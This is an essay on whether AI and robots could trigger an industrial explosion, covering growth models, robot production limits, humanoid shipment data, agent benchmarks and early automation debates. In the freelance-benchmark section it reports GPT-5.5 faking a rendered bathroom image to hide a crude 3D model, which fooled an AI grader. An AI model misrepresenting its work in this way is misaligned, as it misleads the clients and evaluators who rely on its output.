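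Suppose that each year an automated industry makes new machines worth half as much as its existing ones, and loses a tenth of its existing machines' value to wear. If it puts all the new machines to work, it grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2.1 years |
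| People consume half the output | 15% | 5.0 years |
| New machines take an extra year to start work | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Machines run twice as many hours without wearing out faster | 90% | 1.1 years |

Consumption slows growth more than one might expect, because the industry still has to replace as many worn-out machines from a smaller supply of new ones.

In every row the doubling time stays constant, so this growth would become an explosion only if the machines also kept improving. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that software feedback fades if *r*, the returns to research effort, is below 1, while copying factories would keep output growing exponentially even without research. Any improvement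 in technology would add to that growth.

### Three stages and a billion robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar expect industry to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who might produce ten times as much within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the factories reproduce themselves about once a year using present-day physical technology. Finally, machines that build things atom by atom cut the doubling time to weeks or even days.

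Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced much of this debate, made a similar case in a 2023 interview with Patel. Benjamin Todd puts numbers on the idea in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), and credits Shulman in the forum version, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. Todd starts with humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling of production, as they did for solar power, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost to about $11,000. He thinks robots could eventually work for less than $1 an hour, and that converted factories, especially car plants, could supply a billion robots a year within five years.

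He bases the billion on how much material car plants handle. A car weighs about as much as 20 humanoid robots, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so by weight the industry could make well over a billion robots a year. But weight may be the wrong measure, because a robot has many small, precise joints that take time to make and assemble.

### What the input-output tables imply

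In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, calculates the fastest rate at which about 400 industries could grow together if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. He uses official statistics: the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and figures for the equipment and buildings each industry needs. Von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing automaton, also devised the method for finding this maximum rate.

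Binder finds that an industry run by machines, growing at its maximum rate, would double its output about once a year. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, most investment replaces things that have worn out, and more factories would be little use without more workers. An economy growing that fast would make mainly machinery, metals, energy and buildings.

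The result doesn't require very cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. In a longer version of the calculation, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimates and factories kept their current hours.

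He then allows for poorer ores, more expensive energy, a one-month wait for equipment and a six-month wait for buildings. The doubling time is then 1.2 years if factories run at the level they could sustain in a national emergency, or nine months if they never stop. With moderate consumption, these figures rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

Those rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* starts from today's mix, which has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Machinery output could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and about two more years to double again. Binder treats utility output as the best single guide to the size of the economy, because everything else needs energy.

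This makes Davidson and Hadshar's first stage look optimistic. In Binder's model, even with full automation, energy production takes nearly eight years to grow eightfold at present factory hours. People directed by AI would therefore have to get much of their tenfold gain from using existing plants and power better.

Binder's estimates are conservative in one respect, because he assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates how much faster growth could be if engineers stopped building things that only human workers need and used cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. But Binder also assumes that AI and robots can already do every necessary job, and he does not estimate when that will be true.

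### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

An average across 400 industries can hide one essential part that nobody can make quickly. Closure is the share of its parts and inputs that a production system can make itself. A system with 96% closure has to buy only 4% of its inputs, so it produces 25 units for each unit brought in from outside. At 90% closure it produces 10, and at 99% it produces 100.

High closure lets a system produce much more from a limited outside supply, but that supply still limits its growth. If a system with 96% closure gets the other 4% from a supply that grows by 5% a year, the whole system can't grow faster than 5% a year for long. Raising closure to 98% doubles the output that the same supply can support, but only once. The system can grow at its own pace only when it makes the last 4% itself.

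Von Neumann avoided this problem by giving his automaton an unlimited supply of finished parts. A 1980 NASA summer study had to deal with it, and its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a solar-powered factory on the Moon that would mine lunar soil, extract the materials it needed, make parts and assemble a copy of itself. The team imagined sending a 100-tonne "seed" that could reproduce in a year.

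Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, though these factories didn't copy themselves. NASA's team said the rest, sometimes called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to send from Earth but hard to make on the Moon. The team also recognised that, besides making every kind of part, the factory must make enough of each, fast enough.

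At 96% closure, the first copy of a 100-tonne factory would need 4 tonnes from Earth. If the number of factories doubled every year, the tenth year alone would require about 2,000 tonnes. Sustaining that growth would take a large space programme. Otherwise, growth would slow to the rate at which rockets could deliver supplies.

The world economy already makes all its own parts and lacks only a way to manufacture workers. A single company or country makes a much smaller share of its own parts. Binder's main calculation ignores trade, so in effect it assumes that America could make its imports at home much as its factories make similar goods. That is a strong assumption for the most advanced chips and the machines that print them.

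A reader of Binder's series asked whether chip production would hold everything else back. Binder doubted it, because chips would be a small part of total investment and the economy could build more capacity in advance. But he acknowledged he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his tables might not show a bottleneck inside a larger sector.

### The weak-link argument

By contrast, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". When farming became far more productive, food got cheaper and farming's share of the economy shrank, so each further improvement in farming added less to overall growth. Automation could likewise make most goods abundant and leave growth depending on the few things that remain scarce.

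In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years despite many revolutionary machines. Jones thinks AI could raise that rate, but he expects weak links, such as the need for human decisions, to delay the largest gains.

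Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a formula. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs suddenly become free and unlimited, and the output of every other task stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means tasks are poor substitutes.

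| What AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

In the left-hand column, infinitely productive AI in every office job would raise output by less than a fifth. The right-hand column assumes easier substitution and shows how much this result depends on σ. Few economists would expect substitution to be that easy across the whole economy.

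Binder reaches a much higher figure for a similar case. He says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The figures differ because Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder moves the workers freed from the other 19 tasks to the last one. With 20 times as many people doing that task, the economy could produce 20 times as much, even if no task could substitute for another.

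Binder's version is more reasonable over ten years than over one, because people need time to retrain. Some people can't do the remaining work at all, so the version would be a good description if the last task were simple assembly but a poor one if it were making the optics for chip-printing machines.

The kind of work left to people also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport, none of which helps to make steel. Binder counts physical output, whereas the economists measure the value of everything people buy. Factories could therefore multiply very quickly while GDP rose more slowly, because people would spend a growing share of their income on care, teaching and other things that machines had not made cheap.

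Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, which reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Binder about what happens under full automation but disagree about how soon it could arrive.

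The historical half of the paper gives the weak-link argument its best support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, however much the existing machines improved. But they had to measure the history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The paper is also a draft. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July critique by a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040.

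Historical rates might be a poor guide if companies can direct AI at whatever is holding them back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model applies new ideas to all tasks in the same way. In reality, companies would have the strongest reason to automate the scarcest task, because it would command the highest price. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow faster than the human population. These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, but Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

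### Lead times and wartime production

Even a cheap input can take a long time to supply. Mining is only about 1% of output in the fast-growing economy Binder describes, so he finds that even much higher mining costs would do little to slow growth. But a new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and spending more can shorten only part of that time. Power plants need permits and grid connections, and chip factories need specialised equipment that few companies make.

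Binder's results are sensitive to these delays. If the economy saved 30% of its income and new capacity started work at once, energy output would take 3.8 years to double. With an average delay of one year, it would take 6.7 years. He thinks a robot workforce could build most buildings in three to six months. He also expects that regulation would not stop the process, because a country that allowed it would soon become far richer than its neighbours. That competition might well weaken opposition over several decades, but this is far from certain in the first five years.

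Physical products that already work can also spread slowly. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robotics company whose machines worked well but were still far from universal six years later, perhaps because they needed maintenance and had low profit margins. It gives Waymo's driverless taxis as another example. Robots that paid for themselves in six weeks would attract much more investment, but their owners would still have to make them reliable and build the factories.

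People who expect rapid growth often reply that countries at war have transformed their industries within a few years. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) measured how quickly production grew before and after several sudden increases in demand.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
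| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About level | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About level | 1.7 times |

These cases support the claim that factories can change products quickly, but not Todd's figure of a billion robots within five years. Production would have to grow tenfold every year from the roughly 10,000 a year that Todd assumes. Even at the rate for synthetic rubber, the fastest in the table, it would reach only about 22 million a year after five years. Wartime governments could also order companies to convert their plants. Western countries made artillery shells without being at war themselves, so that figure may be a better guide to how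 fast production grows from high demand alone.

Denain and Rivière also estimate that humanoid factories produce about as many robots per square foot as car factories produce cars. If that is right, converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million robots a year. Todd's estimate, which is based on weight, is more than ten times higher. Making a billion robots a year would require about 2,000 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, unless factories could produce many more robots per square foot.

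Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints. Going from 10 million a year to a billion would take almost seven more doublings. But they assume ordinary human managers and mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. Wartime production has the same limitation as a comparison, because tanks can't help to build more tanks in the way that good enough robots could help to build the next factory.

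### Organisms as self-reproducing machines

Some organisms reproduce far faster than anything in Binder's tables. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a couple of days using little more than light, air and minerals dissolved in water. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, uses the fastest-reproducing organisms as one clue to how fast a physical economy could grow, alongside thermodynamic limits.

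Organisms are good evidence that physics allows a doubling time of days, but weak evidence that industry will reach one. Bacteria in a rich broth take in many ready-made ingredients, so they make fewer of their own inputs than they seem to. They grow more slowly when they have to make those ingredients from sugar and salts. Organisms also build at tiny scales, mostly from common elements in water, while industry has to make steel, turbines and very pure silicon. Larger animals take much longer to reproduce, and an elephant needs over a decade to mature.

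Nobody knows how to design an artificial organism that makes industrial goods. Davidson and Hadshar's third stage depends on AI working this out, so it needs a great deal of successful research as well as cheap labour. Even if that research succeeded, fast-growing factories would eventually run short of land, energy or places to release their waste heat, just as duckweed stops spreading when it has covered the pond. However, Binder thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

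### If software feedback comes first

Binder's calculation requires AI that can do human work, but not superintelligence. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, and that automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

The start date still depends heavily on software, because the main thing missing is a machine that handles unfamiliar physical work reliably. If software feedback produced AI far better than the best engineers, that AI might solve the problem quickly, find substitutes for scarce parts and plan thousands of building projects at once. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. That is hard to believe, because a single factory takes six to nine months to build in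 China, one of the fastest places to build, and its suppliers have to expand as well. Superintelligent planners might shorten these delays considerably, but they would start with the mines, power plants and machine tools people had already built.

Without software feedback, the industrial build-up would probably start later but might face fewer shortages, since companies would have more time to make robots, chips and power plants. An early intelligence explosion would therefore bring forward the start of industrial feedback by more than the first large increase in output. In Binder's model, energy output would double in early 2033 if AI and robots able to do all the necessary work arrived at the end of 2028, the economy saved half its income, and building took six months on average.

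## What machines now design, build and operate

In 2026 machines do some of the jobs in Binder's fully automated economy very well, but people still do much of the design, nearly all of the construction and most of the repairs. Many of the published results come from the companies that sell the machines.

### Designing chips and robots

Software has arranged the components of computer chips for decades, so AI has to beat older programs as well as people. The best-known AI system for this task is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's largest blocks, such as its memory units. A good layout keeps the connecting wires short without crowding any area. AlphaChip places one block at a time, receives a score for the finished layout and learns from many attempts. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that AlphaChip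 took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers.

Outside researchers were less impressed. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a 1980s method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. On a test design with 532 large blocks, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring and a better overall score, with much less time and computing power.

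AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that their critics had not followed the published method or normal machine-learning practice. They added that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of its AI chips and in its Axion data-centre processors. The critics later repeated their test with a pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024, and reached the same conclusion.

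Both sides could be right. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that a cheaper program would have done worse. Outsiders can't make that comparison without Google's confidential chip designs.

The gains from AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, are easier to interpret, although these figures also come from Google. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that one scheduling rule the system produced recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Faster code for another program cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1%. The system also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and Google checked that the circuit still gave correct results.

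AI has made only slight improvements to the chips, data centres and software it runs on. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress, and tripling efficiency would take about 110 such gains. An automated system could conceivably find that many, since it can keep searching wherever a computer can score the result.

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate much more of chip design. Engineers still decide what a chip should do, weigh cost against speed and approve the design before manufacture. An error they miss can delay the chip by months.

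Automated robot design is at an earlier stage. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews et al., 2023), a laptop designed a small walking robot in 26 seconds, starting from a block that couldn't walk. The researchers then cast the robot in silicone and pumped air through it to make it move. A humanoid is a much harder design problem because it has motors, gears, wiring and batteries.

### Factories that run without workers

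Some factories ran with almost nobody on the floor long before the current AI boom. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to assemble other robots since about 2001, and can reportedly leave them unattended for weeks. *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes a Dutch factory where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers. The factory still had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China.

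These factories need little intelligence because engineers make sure each part arrives in the same position every time. FANUC's robots also don't reproduce themselves in von Neumann's sense, since they rely on motors, castings and chips from other factories, which often still employ many people.

Most factory robots do a few repetitive jobs. About 59% of new ones move materials or load and unload other machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. People have to install and program each robot and rearrange the work around it, which can easily cost more than the robot itself.

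The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 9% more industrial robots in 2025 than the year before. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* puts the total at about 5.08 million, with 603,000 newly installed. These figures imply a net increase of about 420,000, so roughly three in ten new robots made up for old ones going out of service. China installed 59% of the new robots.

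At 9% a year, the stock of robots doubles in about eight years, while the economy in Binder's fully automated case doubles in about one. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7.5% a year from 2025. The robot industry is therefore not forecasting an industrial explosion this decade, though forecasts like this would probably miss a sudden improvement in what robots can do.

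### Humanoid robots shipped in 2026

Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, from a far smaller base. Nobody knows exactly how many of these robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a fourth, from the market research firm IDC.

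| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, counting Chinese makers only | More than 30,000 |

Robot makers disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Agibot, the largest maker, includes robots that have a human-like torso but move on wheels. Its rival Unitree, which would lead if only robots with legs counted, objects to this, as El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) explains.

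Forecasts of humanoid shipments for the whole year vary even more. Counterpoint expects over 50,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics expects about 60,000 this year and half a million a year by 2030. Bank of America forecasts 90,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Given IDC's first-half count, that would require about 65,000 in the second half. The bank expects 1.2 million by 2030, which is below what Denain and Rivière thought clearly achievable if demand surged.

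Most of these humanoids don't work in factories. By Counterpoint's figures, 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data, 19% to guiding people in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing therefore received about 2,800 humanoids in six months, equal to less than 1% of the number of industrial robots that factories probably installed in the same period. Smart Analytics says over 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications", but that category could include robots that greet shoppers.

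The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* gives an even lower figure for 2025, about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold. It says most current applications remain specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many buyers wanted the robots for research or data collection, and that carmakers were testing only "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" in their plants.

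American companies have attracted much attention but shipped few robots. Chinese makers account for more than 97% of Smart Analytics' total, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for Tesla, Figure, Agility and all other makers outside China. Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas robot is famous for its demonstrations, has not yet deployed it at scale.

### What slows the building of chips and data centres

A modern chip plant is one of the most automated factories in the world. Overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, while people maintain the equipment and investigate faults. But building the plant takes thousands of construction workers, along with machines from a few suppliers.

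Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it sold just 44 of them in 2024. Each machine contains mirrors and lasers that specialised suppliers take a long time to make. Memory is another constraint, because AI chips need stacks of very fast memory and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it.

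A shortage of power can delay a data centre even when the chips are ready. A developer may finish the building within a year or two but wait longer for a grid connection, large transformers or gas turbines. Better AI can help engineers use existing chips and power more efficiently, as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule does. It does much less to increase the supply of lithography machines or transformers, because their makers have to expand factories and train staff first.

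### An AI that ran a shop

Running a business that exists mostly on a computer has been an easier test for AI because it doesn't require hands. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers. People did the physical work, such as filling the fridge.

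*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them and told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. These were failures of judgement and memory, since Claude handled many individual steps well, including finding suppliers for unusual requests.

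A second trial later that year used newer models and better tools for tracking costs. The business mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still persuade the models to make bad deals. Both trials predate the best current models and had unusually mischievous customers, so they are better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often they fail now.

### AI agents doing freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a broader test based on real freelance projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on the website Upwork, who took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its result with the professional's. The project counts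 as automated only if a reasonable client would judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July. The technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) reports Anthropic's November results in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

| When reported | Model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
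| At launch, October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score has doubled about every three months, but the test's maximum score leaves room for only one more doubling. Better models caused only part of the rise. By July the Center for AI Safety was also giving agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise each draft.

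Scores also depend on who does the grading. The center built an AI judge that agreed with human graders on older models but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice. Anthropic's 41.3% is therefore much stronger evidence if people did the grading.

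Even the better results in July had obvious faults. Fable 5's engagement ring looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone looked careless, and the center judged that no client would accept any of the three Fable 5 examples it published. The length of a project did not predict whether an agent would succeed. Agents finished in minutes some work that takes people hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, are therefore a poor guide to this kind of work.

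Cost was also still a problem in July. The center capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project used the full amount and 15.8% succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelance price of $633. At a 41.3% success rate, each would cost about $360. These figures are upper limits because most attempts finish below the cap, but they leave out the time clients spend identifying bad results.

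The test excludes physical work, direct contact with clients and projects that need long-term evaluation. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as scores on such tests rise. But they say high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work supports this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Work with that score can still need to be redone. But progress has been fast here too. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task.

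### Will robots learn to use their hands?

Physical work is further behind, and much of the disagreement about it concerns hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. He has built robots for most of his career, including two humanoid models that his company Rethink Robotics sold to factories. He now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he also competes with humanoid makers for investment. His argument, published in autumn 2025, is roughly this:

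1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects about as well as people do.
2. People rely heavily on touch and force. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip.
3. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots mainly on video, which records neither touch nor force.
4. AI learned speech, images and text from data that engineers already knew how to record and represent. Nobody has an equivalent way to record and replay touch.
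5. So these robots are learning from the wrong data, and profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Brooks illustrates the second step with an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

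The experiment shows how much touch helps, but the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, though, which many robots can't. A robot working at a quarter of a person's speed could do about as much in a 168-hour week as the person does in 40 hours, if it broke nothing. Touch matters more for jobs such as threading a cable through a tight space, where a small mistake can ruin the part.

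Robot-learning researchers have two main answers. One is that vision and enough varied practice will teach robots much of what they need. Figure argues that a humanoid sees and moves much as a person does, so it can learn directly from videos of people. Physical Intelligence, a start-up, reported in *π0.5* (2025) that robots with simple two-finger grippers could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data. The robots performed better as they were trained in more homes. This is good evidence that learned skills can carry over to new places, but tidying needs little force or precision.

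The other answer is to collect the missing data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has a person wear a glove rigidly attached to a robot hand. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on its joints, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks thinks such work is promising but far from capturing everything a human hand feels.

Companies are also combining world models with models that turn images and instructions into movements. They hope this will help robots with long tasks, where conditions change.

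In the latest result, Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, in which an AI controls two simulated robot arms, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that general AI progress is carrying over to robot control. But Anthropic ran the test, and simulators tend to be least accurate about friction and contact, where touch matters most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in real homes and workplaces, and names self-driving cars as the notable exception. Driving mostly involves avoiding contact, so it is weak evidence against Brooks.

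Brooks's case also counts only against a robot that can take over any manual job without changes to the job. Manufacturers can instead change the job, as delivery companies did when they adopted soft packages that suction cups can grip. An industry run by machines could redesign many products and factories so that simple grippers were enough. Repairing old equipment would be harder, because it wasn't designed for robots.

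### How much of the production chain is automated

The table gives a rough estimate for each step between an idea and a working factory. The estimates are judgements about typical practice at well-equipped companies in 2026, and some plants are far ahead of others.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do | Automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Layouts, simulations, drawings and code | Set requirements, make trade-offs, approve the result | Partly |
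| Mining and refining | Drive trucks at some mines, control furnaces and chemical plants | Explore, blast, deal with faults | Partly |
| Running power plants | Control routine operation | Supervise and handle emergencies | Mostly |
| Making standard parts, including chips | Cut, mould, print and move them | Set up machines and solve problems | Mostly |
| Assembly | Weld, fasten and place identical parts | Fit cables and soft parts, cope with variation | Partly |
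| Ordering, sales and accounts | Routine transactions and a growing share of other computer work | Negotiate, handle exceptions, take responsibility | Partly |
| Building factories and power lines | A few repetitive tasks | Nearly everything on site | Hardly |
| Maintenance and repair | Detect many faults | Find the cause and fix it | Hardly |

Construction and repair, at the bottom of the table, can limit industrial feedback. If people still have to build and maintain factories that run without workers, the number of factories can grow only as fast as human crews can do that work.

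## Earlier predictions and how they turned out

### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 the journal *Science* carried two opposing views on whether people could lose control of machines they had built. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, gave his view in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which makes them both effective and dangerous. His main example was an IBM program for checkers (draughts) that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener reasoned roughly as follows:

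1. A learning machine can find strategies that its designer did not foresee.
2. It works so fast that people may understand what it did only after it has finished.
3. People can't correct a machine in time if they don't understand what it is doing.
4. So they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

He imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine in this argument only has to be faster than a person, not cleverer.

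Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied that September. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

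Samuel's own program was awkward for his argument because it eventually played like a good county player, far better than Samuel did. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that this helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in". Samuel was right that he had chosen the program's goal and written the rules by which it learned. But Wiener's warning didn't depend on machines having a will, since the bottle factory in his example does exactly what its owner told it to do. In his 1981 comments on Wiener's work, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still described Wiener as obsessed with the dangers of automation, though he acknowledged that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to require humans.

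In a 1952 article about mechanical chess players, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine might surpass its designer by trying strategies at random and keeping the ones that won. The designer would only have to supply the test of success. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he suggested that intelligence might largely be the ability to select well among possibilities. If so, engineers could amplify it much as engines amplify muscle power. Google's AlphaEvolve works on a similar principle and has the same limitation, since someone must provide a reliable test.

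In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener argued that a machine could make another in its own image, meaning one that does the same things even if it looks different. Like von Neumann's automaton, such a machine would produce copies, but not necessarily improvements. He also predicted "an ever more demanding struggle against the limitations of our intelligence" rather than a life of ease (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

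### Forecasts with dates

In his *Science* article, Wiener reported that some friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction himself. It took about 23 years, according to a note in an annotated edition of the article. He was bolder about industry. In an old press report reproduced by Afflictor, he gave robot factories "10 or 20 years to come into their own", and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* he expected demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly. American manufacturing employment kept growing until 1979.

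Forecasts of machines with general intelligence did worse. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous ones to their original sources. The table combines the forecasts he found with three later ones.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
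| I. J. Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 13 to 30 years | Not by 1989 |
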